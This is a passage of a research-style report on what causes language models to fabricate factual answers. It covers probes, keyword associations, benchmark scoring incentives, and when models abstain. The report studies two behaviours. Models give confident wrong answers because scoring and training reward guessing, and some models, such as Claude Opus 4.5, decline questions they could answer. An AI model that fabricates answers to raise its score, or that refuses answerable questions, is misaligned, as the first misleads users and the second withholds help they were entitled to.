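| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
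| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

In six of the eight settings, most errors occurred on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly. Misreading the description can't explain many of these errors, because when Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the error rate was zero in six settings and at most 3.4% in the others.

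A model can answer the yes-or-no probes correctly by luck. In the high setting, GPT-5.2 made 159 errors with both probes right and 133 with exactly one right. If each of those single misses was a 50-50 guess about a fact the model lacked, about as many guesses would have been right, and some 133 of the 159 errors would involve a lucky probe. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the same calculation for Claude in the high setting gives 107 lucky cases, more than its 66 errors. For Gemini in that setting, it gives 18 out of 74, so luck can't explain most of Gemini's errors. Gemini had helped write the questions, which may explain its low error rate but not the errors it still made.

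Claude's improvement with more reasoning also suggests that it had facts it wasn't using. Its overall error rate fell by almost three quarters, while the share of questions for which it answered both probes correctly rose only from 76% to 86%.

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) suggests why a model might pass the probes and still fail the comparison. In its fine-tuning experiments, models tended to learn which words occur together instead of the underlying fact. These associations were often enough to answer a direct question but not to reason with the fact.

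### Keywords that favor the wrong name

Hu and colleagues couldn't inspect the internals of the commercial models. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used open models to measure which words in a question favor which answer. In their example, the model is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was on the Warner Bros. Records label but had no association with the act All-Stars. The All-Stars clause rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him, possibly because it associates Warner Bros. more strongly with him.

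For each question, the researchers computed a margin, the average log probability per token of the wrong name minus that of the right name. They measured the effect of a keyword, such as an award or a university, as the change in this margin when they neutralized the keyword by replacing its internal representation with the average over the model's vocabulary. They tested Llama 3.1 8B only on scientist questions for which it had passed both probes.

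The average effect was 0.45 on questions the model got wrong and 0.50 on those it got right. Neutralizing nearby words of the same length had almost no effect (0.04 and 0.00, respectively). A few words can therefore largely determine the choice, but they do so as much when the model is right as when it is wrong.

Tong and colleagues next measured binding, the strength of the link between a name and a keyword. They asked the model to describe each scientist 20 times and counted how often the keyword appeared. On questions the model got wrong, the keyword appeared in 41% of descriptions of the scientist whose profile contains it and in 8% of descriptions of the other scientist. The difference, after rounding, was 34 percentage points, compared with 32 on questions the model got right, so a strong binding is not in itself a sign of error. The keywords also came from attributes that distinguish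 the two profiles, so a strong binding may simply mean that the model has learned a true fact about one scientist.

Keywords did conflict more often on questions the model got wrong, favoring opposite answers in 19.3% of pairs, compared with 13.7% on questions it got right. To test whether these conflicts matter, the researchers took 91 errors with a strong conflict, neutralized one or both keywords, and drew ten new answers to each question.

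| Keyword neutralized | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one favoring the wrong name | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| The one favoring the right name | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Neutralizing unrelated words instead of the misleading keyword left the share of right answers at 38.0%. This is strong evidence that a misleading association can cause an error that the model would otherwise avoid. But it doesn't support the prediction of a narrow probability spread. Before any intervention, more than a third of the sampled answers were right, so many of these errors were more like the example of the composer's birthplace than a confident error. Selecting questions with a strong conflict may have favored such cases.

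A further experiment varied how often the training text linked names and keywords. Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and trained three small models on 40 sentences about each person. The split ranged from each person appearing equally often with two institutions to each appearing 28 times with one and twice with the other, with the more frequent institution reversed between the two members of a pair. The test prompts supplied both biographies and listed the same institution in each, so the institution gave no information about the answer. Mentioning the wrong person's usual institution instead of the right person's still moved the margin toward the wrong person.

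With equal exposure, this shift was close to zero. With the most unequal exposure, it was 0.06 for Llama 3.2, 0.23 for Qwen2.5 and 0.56 for Ministral 3, so the odds per token changed by a factor of 1.07 to 1.76. The shift rose in all nine training runs, three for each model. Relative frequency therefore affects which name a model prefers even when the prompt contains all the relevant facts, though the size of the effect depends on the model. The experiment measured preferences but did not count wrong answers.

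Tong and colleagues also used these effects to build an error detector. The program finds the most influential keyword, deletes it and measures the remaining keywords again. If the original answer was wrong, the margin often shifts toward the right one. In one example, deleting "received an honorary doctorate" moved the margin from 0.67 in favor of Peter Higgs, the wrong answer, to 0.33 in favor of Stephen Hawking. If the original answer was right, the deletion usually leaves the margin between the two names close to zero.

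A classifier trained on these effects and on the model's internal states had an AUROC of 0.91 on scientist questions where both probes were right, and 0.79 on all scientist questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.52 and 0.53, barely better than chance. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because it trains on labeled answers and receives the competing name, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Without that name, its AUROC on the first group of questions fell to 0.87 for Llama, 0.76 for Qwen and 0.74 for Mistral. Llama's score is still far above semantic entropy's, which suggests that measuring an answer's dependence on particular words can reveal errors that measuring its spread doesn't.

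### Famous names and wrong answers

Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from the length, page views and external links of the Wikipedia article. In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. If models simply preferred the name that occurs more often in their training text, they should make more errors in those cases. GPT-5.2 in the high setting was wrong on 8.2% of questions when the wrong candidate was more famous and on 13.5% when that candidate wasn't. For Claude in the low setting, the rates were 17.4% and 34.2%.

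This refutes the crude version of the view, that fame alone misleads the model. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut links a particular person to a particular attribute, such as an award or an institution. Their conclusion fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy depends on how often documents mention the subject and the answer together.

Fame may also have two opposite effects in this test. A question about Witten and Einstein requires the model to recall that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, which rules him out. Einstein's fame strengthens his association with the rest of the description, but it also means that the corpus states many times that he won. When GPT-5.2 in the high setting missed only the probe about the wrong candidate, it answered 46% of questions incorrectly, compared with 32% when it missed only the probe about the right one. Better coverage of a famous wrong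 candidate could therefore prevent more errors than the stronger associations cause.

The refined view is more plausible but harder to refute, because after almost any error, someone can find an association that favored the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure training frequencies and can't identify them as the cause of each error. The experiment with invented people supports the view better, because Tong and colleagues set the frequencies before measuring the preferences.

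Even if the refined view is right, it may apply to only a minority of errors on ordinary trivia. Tong and colleagues classified errors using separate probes and repeated answers. In 35% of errors on the full set of scientist questions, the model had the right fact but a competing association led it to a wrong answer. This share was 57% on questions where both probes were right, but only 11% on TriviaQA, where 37% of errors came from missing knowledge and 48% from wrong knowledge, meaning the model had learned something false. A stronger association might also explain how a model learns something false, but in those cases a simpler question wouldn't bring out the right answer.

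## The view that training and scoring reward guessing

A model that lacks a fact, or has learned a misleading association, could still decline to answer. According to the last of the five explanations, gaps in a model's knowledge are inevitable, but answering anyway is a learned behavior that post-training and developers' tests encourage.

In its strongest form, the view predicts that two models with the same knowledge can fabricate answers at very different rates. It also predicts that changing the reward for abstaining will change a model's fabrication rate even if the model learns no new facts.

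### Expected scores

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. In OpenAI's example of an unknown birthday, a guess of September 10 has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses will get about three right and 997 wrong, and will outrank a model that always abstains.

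*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves a general version of this argument, in addition to its theorems about base models. Suppose a test-taker doesn't know which of a finite list of responses the grader will accept, but the grader always accepts at least one and never accepts an abstention. The responses' chances of acceptance then add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a chance above zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however little the test-taker knows.

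The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. If a model abstains with probability a and otherwise makes a guess that is right with probability p, its average reward is (1 − a)p, which rises as a falls. For an obscure birthday, p is so small that guessing more often barely raises the reward. But a model could learn to answer on questions where guesses often succeed and then do the same for birthdays.

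A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The threshold is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.90 for a penalty of 9. The table applies the rule to the three invented cases introduced at the start, using the probability the model gives its most likely answer.

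| Question | Probability | No penalty | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Birthplace of the composer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| Birthday of an obscure person | 0.003 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |

Without a penalty, the model should answer all three questions. With a penalty of 1, it should still give the wrong answer that the composer was born in Vienna. The rule maximizes the average score over many questions where the model's answer has a probability of 0.60, but it doesn't prevent an error on any one of them. With a penalty of 3 or more, the model should answer only the question about Australia.

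A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors. If errors earn nothing and "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 0.75, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3.

The rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a model gives 95% probability to each of a group of answers, but only 70% of them are right. With a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer, its probabilities imply that it should answer, but doing so would lose an average of 2 points per question. A penalty can discourage guesses the model is unsure of, but not confident errors.

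### What the main benchmarks reward

To find out how common this incentive is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations featured on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. The evaluations included two multiple-choice exams (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), a test of software repair (SWE-bench), and a set of very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam). Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

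The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply admitting that the model doesn't know might score only 3 or 4, because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing fabricated details could score 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure fabrication either, because a model that answered every question falsely with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

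The survey covers only prominent leaderboards. One of the four, Stanford's HELM, has hundreds of tests in its full collection, and some of them accept "I don't know" as the right answer. The survey shows that an incentive to guess exists, but showing that it causes fabrication would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

At least one prominent ranking has since changed its scoring. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gave 4% of the weight in its Intelligence Index to avoiding fabricated answers and 8% to accuracy on the same questions. Those weights are now 5% and 10%. The change has begun to affect rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that Google model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Accuracy still counts for twice as much, and most of the index's other tests give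 no credit for admitting ignorance.

### Telling models how they will be scored

The *Nature* paper proposes an "open rubric", which means stating the scoring rule in the question. A model could then guess freely on an exam with no penalty for errors and be more cautious elsewhere, as students do.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a method that reduces fabrication would help or hurt a model's score on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. Each cell of the table shows the average score without this check, followed by the score with it.

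| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | L = 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

Most tests don't state the rule or penalize wrong answers. Under those conditions, the check lowered every model's score, but it removed more wrong answers than right ones. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the error rate. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate fell from 28% without the check (0.71 − 0.43) to 9% with it (0.61 − 0.52), while its accuracy fell by 10 points. GPT-5's error rate fell by 30 points, or about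 two thirds, while its accuracy fell by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check despite the drop in errors.

With the rule stated, the check raised every score, but the check used when there was no penalty was a different one. The instructions for that case now told the model always to answer, so Kalai and colleagues had it pick the better of its two answers instead. Gemini's earlier loss of 10 points and its later gain of 2 therefore came from different methods.

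With a penalty of 1, the check raised all four models' scores even when the question didn't mention the penalty. Any penalty above 10/19, or about half a point, would have been enough for Gemini, and the other three models needed less. The penalty therefore matters more to the developer's choice than whether the model is told about it.

Stating the rule has a clearer benefit in the scores without the check. With a penalty of 1, telling the models about it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Both models evidently had some usable information about which of their answers were doubtful, and a sentence in the prompt was enough to make them use it. This supports the view that at least some fabrication results from a model's policy for when to answer rather than from a lack of knowledge.

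Claude Opus 4.5 showed the reverse effect. It declined about a third of the questions when the prompt didn't state the rule. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been declining some questions it could answer correctly.

Two smaller OpenAI models show how many errors can accompany such gains. With the rule unstated, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions, wrong on 20.8% and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini was right more often, on 20.6%, but wrong on 76.8%. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook it with 21.8% right, but its errors rose to 76.7%, nearly ten more wrong answers for each additional right one. Most users would presumably prefer the model that abstained.

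Stating the rule in the prompt still left many errors. All four larger models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the check were all below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score with a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model chose to give were right. Either the models were overconfident or they failed to apply the rule to the confidence they had.

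Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Users rarely say how much an error would harm them, so a test that doesn't state its scoring rule is closer to ordinary use and can measure whether a model infers the stakes without being told. Classifying replies only as correct, wrong or abstaining also ignores useful hedges such as "I would guess". And the experiment wasn't a controlled comparison between models, because each ran with its default settings and at a different cost.

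### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Two experiments published in 2024, on models that are now several generations old, give more direct evidence that training can teach a model to fabricate. Both concern fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses sample questions with good answers. The people who write those answers know things that the model doesn't, or can look them up. If an answer says that the composer was born in Graz and the model has never learned this, the example may mainly teach it to name a city when asked such questions, rather than teach it about the composer.

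Gekhman and colleagues, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions made from Wikidata facts. Before training, they asked the base model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping its size fixed.

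The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the others. As it learned them, its accuracy on separate test questions fell roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of this drop, because by then the model had learned most of the familiar examples but few of the unknown ones. Facts that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong were especially useful for training, and a training set made up only of facts it already answered reliably was not the best choice.

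This shows that fine-tuning on new facts can cause errors, but not that the model learned a habit of guessing. The new facts may instead have damaged its memory of old ones, as happened when Zucchet and colleagues trained their network on facts about new people. Measuring accuracy alone can't separate the two explanations, since both predict more wrong answers.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang and colleagues changed the answers attached to the unfamiliar examples in the training set and looked at how the model then responded to other unfamiliar questions. Its responses drifted toward the answers in those examples. The model produced specific answers of the same kind, in similar proportions, when the examples had specific answers, and tended to abstain when they had "I don't know".

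The form of the model's response follows the training labels because the training penalty is lowest when the model matches the overall mix of answers to questions it can't tell apart, as the ideal guesser does in Zucchet and colleagues' study. Damaged memory doesn't explain this pattern, so the pattern is the better evidence that fabrication is partly learned in post-training.

It also shows that guessing can have causes other than a benchmark's scoring rule, since neither experiment depended on a leaderboard. Fine-tuning a model on expert answers to questions it can't answer could be enough to make it guess, even if the developer ignored every public test.

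### Current results on AA-Omniscience

A test that compares how often current models guess has to count abstentions separately from errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test at Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without a search tool, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, although the prompt doesn't give that figure.

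At its launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy and fewer errors. Among open models, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently guess less when they lacked an answer. Knowing more therefore seems to be separate from guessing less, as the view predicts.

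Two Google models released a few months apart show this more clearly. On the original test, Artificial Analysis measured almost the same accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro (56%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (55%), but net scores of 16 and 33. Subtracting the net score from accuracy shows that the first was wrong on about 40% of questions and the second on about 22%, little more than half as many. The scores don't show what Google changed, but better coverage of the facts in the test can hardly be the reason, since accuracy didn't improve.

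The current version of the test has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy, so the scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. The best-known figure from it is that Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time, as reported by Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% for the model at its medium reasoning setting. But this is not a percentage of all questions, or even of all answers. The definition is

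hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. Voss reports that Carbon answered at least 45% of questions correctly. That leaves at most 55% in the denominator, and 4.2% of that is about 2.3% of all questions.

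The reasoning setting also matters. When Google announced Carbon in October, Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) gave Carbon's rate as 11%, up from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The 11% figure is probably for the high reasoning setting, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) used for its results at the time.

A model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate, since a program that always abstained would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, ranks third at 8%. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1%.

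A model with high accuracy can also have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leads the current test in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). These figures imply that out of every 100 questions, it answers about 12 wrong and abstains or gives a partly right answer on about 9. Its hallucination rate, the share of those 21 questions that it answers wrong, would then be about 57%, although rounding in the published scores means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

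Because of its denominator, the hallucination rate can rise even when a model makes no new errors. If Fable replaced one of its abstentions with a right answer, it would have 80 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Under the Intelligence Index's weights, the two components together would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00. An index meant to discourage guessing can therefore slightly lower a very accurate model's score when it answers one more question correctly. The net score doesn't have this problem, since each new right answer raises it.

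Which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon's net score isn't among the top three, the lowest of which is 64, so at its medium setting it can be right on at most about 66% of questions. It gives fewer right answers than Fable and far fewer wrong ones. If both models' answers stayed the same whatever the penalty, Fable would have the higher average score with penalties up to about 1.2, and Carbon with penalties above about 3.5. In between, which model scores higher depends on Carbon's exact accuracy. Fable would be better for someone looking for leads to check, while Carbon may be better for someone who will act on an answer without checking it.

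## Whether obscure or moderately known subjects draw more fabrication

On the coverage view, a model should fabricate most about the most obscure subjects. But most of the evidence for that view, including the studies that counted documents, doesn't separate refusals from false answers. A model that declines to discuss people who don't appear in its training data might give more false answers about someone slightly better known, like the composer from Graz.

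### Attempts and errors

The fabrication rate is the share of all questions to which a model gives a false answer. It equals the attempt rate (the share of questions to which the model gives a specific answer) times the share of those answers that are wrong. The table uses invented figures.

| Subject | Attempt rate | Wrong share of attempts | Fabrication rate | Fabrication rate if the model always answers |
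|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Moderately known | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Famous | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If the model always answers, its fabrication rate falls steadily as coverage improves. If it usually declines questions about obscure subjects, the rate peaks for moderately known ones. Between obscure and moderately known subjects, the share of questions it attempts quadruples while the share of those answers that are wrong falls by a little less than half, so the fabrication rate doubles. With these shares of wrong answers, the peak disappears if the model attempts more than 42% of the questions about obscure subjects (0.40/0.95).

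The fabrication rate also equals the attempt rate minus the share of questions the model answers correctly. For moderately known subjects, that is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Fabrication therefore peaks at moderately known subjects when the model attempts to answer questions about them but hasn't yet learned the facts.

A peak in fabrication at moderately known subjects can be a side effect of sensible abstention, and even an ideally cautious model would have one. Suppose a calibrated model answers only when its best answer has a probability of at least 0.50, the right threshold when a wrong answer loses one point. It never fabricates about the most obscure subjects because it doesn't answer questions about them. It is wrong about half the time on subjects just above the threshold, and less often on better-known ones. Raising the threshold to 0.90 lowers the peak error rate to 10% and moves the peak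 to better-known subjects.

Whether fabrication peaks for moderately known subjects also depends on the measure. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues define "hallucination rate" as the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which falls steadily in the invented example as subjects become better known. Artificial Analysis leaves right answers out of the denominator, so its rate would be 0.19 for obscure subjects, 0.67 for moderately known ones and 0.60 for famous ones. The rate for famous subjects would therefore be about three times the rate for obscure ones.

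In practice, the share of questions that models attempt varies enough to outweigh differences in what they know. For one part of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues had a language model write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia articles, then tested 13 models from 2024 on them. They reported how often each model declined to answer and what share of its answers was wrong. The fabrication rates below are the share of questions attempted multiplied by the share of answers that were wrong.

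| Model | Attempt rate | Wrong share of attempts | Fabrication rate | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 48% | 8% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43% | 27% | 12% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 37% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 45% | 43% | 53% |
| Mistral Nemo | 99% | 76% | 75% | 24% |

Llama 3.1 8B gave the fewest right answers of all 13 models and also fabricated the least. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B but attempted far more questions. For every 100 questions, it gave about 10 more right answers and 22 more false ones.

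### Familiar names and the default refusal

For fabrication to peak at moderately known subjects, a model must decline to answer about unfamiliar names but answer about slightly familiar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found internal features that could produce this behavior in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and is active when its weight is above zero.

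The researchers asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known names and on unknown names. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of subject. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent song "Turquoise Submarine".

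They then altered these features in the post-trained version of Gemma 2 2B and tested it on 100 questions about unknown names. The unaltered model declined some of the questions. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly all of them, and it also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer after the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

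This is causal evidence that the model's refusals depend on a signal about the name. Ferrando and colleagues strengthened a feature by adding a change about twice as large as the internal state, which could have effects that never occur in normal use. The removal experiment is therefore better evidence of what the feature ordinarily does. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

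The unknown-name feature also interfered with recall. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry facts about a subject from its name to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the subject.

The researchers found the features in the base model, before it was trained on when to decline. Post-training apparently linked this existing sign of familiarity to refusal. A circuit study Anthropic published in March 2025 gave a related account, in which refusal is the default and a familiar name switches it off. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) summarizes that study as finding "known answer" features that produce hallucinations when they misfire.

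These accounts suggest how fabrication could peak for moderately known subjects. If a model learns to recognize a name after a few mentions but needs many more to learn the facts about it, there will be subjects for which it no longer refuses to answer but still lacks the facts. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this range in their experiments on Gemma, because they discarded the moderately known subjects, which were the names about which the model got only one fact right.

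### Models that answer whatever the name

A model may have a sign that a subject is familiar and still not use it. Brzezinka studied four post-trained models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones in each of four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each question asked in Polish who or what the name was, to be answered in one sentence.

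Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity of a layer's neurons was just before the model began to answer. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (sum of all the squared activations)

One measure was the entropy of these shares across neurons (not across possible answers), which is low when a few neurons dominate. The other was the sum of the squared shares, which is high when a few neurons dominate. The better of the two separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model and domain. It separated famous from obscure real athletes equally well (0.97 to 1.00), so the result can't be due only to invented names looking odd.

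The models' answers were much less reliable than this signal. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge those about the famous ones. On a strict test, all five answers were right for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes, from the smallest model to the largest. On a more lenient test, which allowed for omissions and for answers that hit the length limit, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified an athlete correctly but added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

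A name can therefore be familiar to a model long before the model is reliable about the person, as the explanation of a middle peak requires. The activity measures detected unfamiliar names but were of little use for predicting which famous athletes a model would get right.

But Bielik's fabrication rate doesn't peak at moderate coverage, because the model almost never declines to answer. Among 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who don't exist, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged reply. Because Bielik attempts nearly every question at every level of coverage, its fabrication rate is nearly the same as the share of its attempted answers that are wrong. That rate is close to 100% for invented athletes and much lower for famous ones, at least in the larger models. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but it can't fully explain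 their rarity, since another model often declined the same questions.

GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo follow the same pattern. Bang and colleagues sorted their Wikipedia questions into ten levels by how central each article is in the site's network of links, a rough proxy for coverage. Both models seldom declined to answer at any level. GPT-4o's answers were also wrong more often about less central articles, so its fabrication rate fell as coverage improved.

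The pattern is similar for code, since models usually write something when given a programming request. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. They checked each programming reply for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist. GPT-5 invented at least one in 29% of its replies for Python, 47% for R, 62% for Elixir and 63% for Scala. Nearly all the models did best in Python, although Claude Opus 4.5's rates varied only from 20% to 30% across the languages. Fan and colleagues suggest that models invent more where their knowledge is niche. This is plausible given how much Python code is online, but the languages differ in other ways too.

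### Models that decline on unfamiliar names

According to Bang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B declined more often to answer Wikipedia questions about less central articles, while the share of its answers that were wrong stayed roughly constant. This implies that it fabricated more often about well-covered subjects than about obscure ones, the opposite of what the coverage view predicts. Claude 3 Sonnet also declined more often on less central articles, but a larger share of its answers about them was wrong. These two trends have opposite effects on fabrication, so Claude 3 Sonnet's fabrication rate could have risen or fallen with coverage.

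Results from a newer model come closer to showing the most fabrication for moderately known subjects. Brzezinka put the same Polish questions to Gemma 4 12B as a check on the Bielik results. Gemma declined to answer on all five tries for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones, but for only 7 of the famous ones. The famous athletes are known mainly in Poland, and Gemma's answers were fully right for only 7 of them on the strict test, so many were probably moderately known subjects for this model.

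That leaves 28 famous athletes about whom Gemma answered at least once but wasn't right all five times. It gave an answer about only 14 obscure athletes and 18 invented ones. These counts fit a peak in fabrication for moderately known subjects, but they are only upper limits on how many athletes the model fabricated about. An answer could also fail the strict test because it hit the length limit, and some of the five replies about a famous athlete may have been refusals. A smaller Gemma 4 model never declined all five times about any athlete, so the pattern isn't common to the whole family.

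Fan and colleagues compared little-known and invented subjects more directly, in a separate set of 350 short questions. For artworks and research papers, they used the same question templates for niche real items and invented ones, with 50 questions in each group. The niche items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which is invented.

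The models declined more often on the invented items and had more trouble with the niche ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item has no consistent trace in the training data, while a niche item often has some. They call this a "dangerous middle zone", where a model has an incentive to guess because the guess might be right.

This supports the first half of a middle peak, where fabrication rises from no coverage to thin coverage. The experiment had no famous items, but there is little doubt that fabrication falls again for those. A more serious concern is that the titles of the fictitious artworks and papers may have sounded invented, in which case models may have declined because of the wording and not because the items were unfamiliar. Bang and colleagues found that models often recognized that names they had made up themselves didn't exist. To avoid this, the researchers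 had two models propose names and a third combine them.

Reasoning before answering also changed how often models declined to answer, but the direction varied by model. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning, especially on niche items, while Fan and colleagues saw the opposite trend in DeepSeek's models. The height of a middle peak in fabrication can therefore depend on a model's settings as well as on what it learned.

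Gemma 4 12B doesn't quite fit these results. It declined slightly more often on obscure athletes than on invented ones, but the difference was four names out of 42 and could easily be chance. The two studies also chose different kinds of obscure subject. Brzezinka's were lower-league athletes about whom a model may have learned nothing, whereas a published paper or a gallery artist has probably left some trace online. Consistent with this, Bielik's internal activity separated obscure from invented athletes (AUROC 0.70 to 0.82) much less clearly than it separated famous from obscure ones, so a model may hardly distinguish a real person with almost no coverage from an invented one.

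HalluLens, an April 2025 preprint by Bang and colleagues, reports another result about moderately known subjects, but its account is contradictory. The researchers invented businesses and events and set them in places that books mention rarely, moderately often or very often. They write that models accepted these inventions as real least often when the places were mentioned moderately often. They then say that models "refuse less and hallucinate more" in those same cases because such places lie near the boundary of a model's knowledge.

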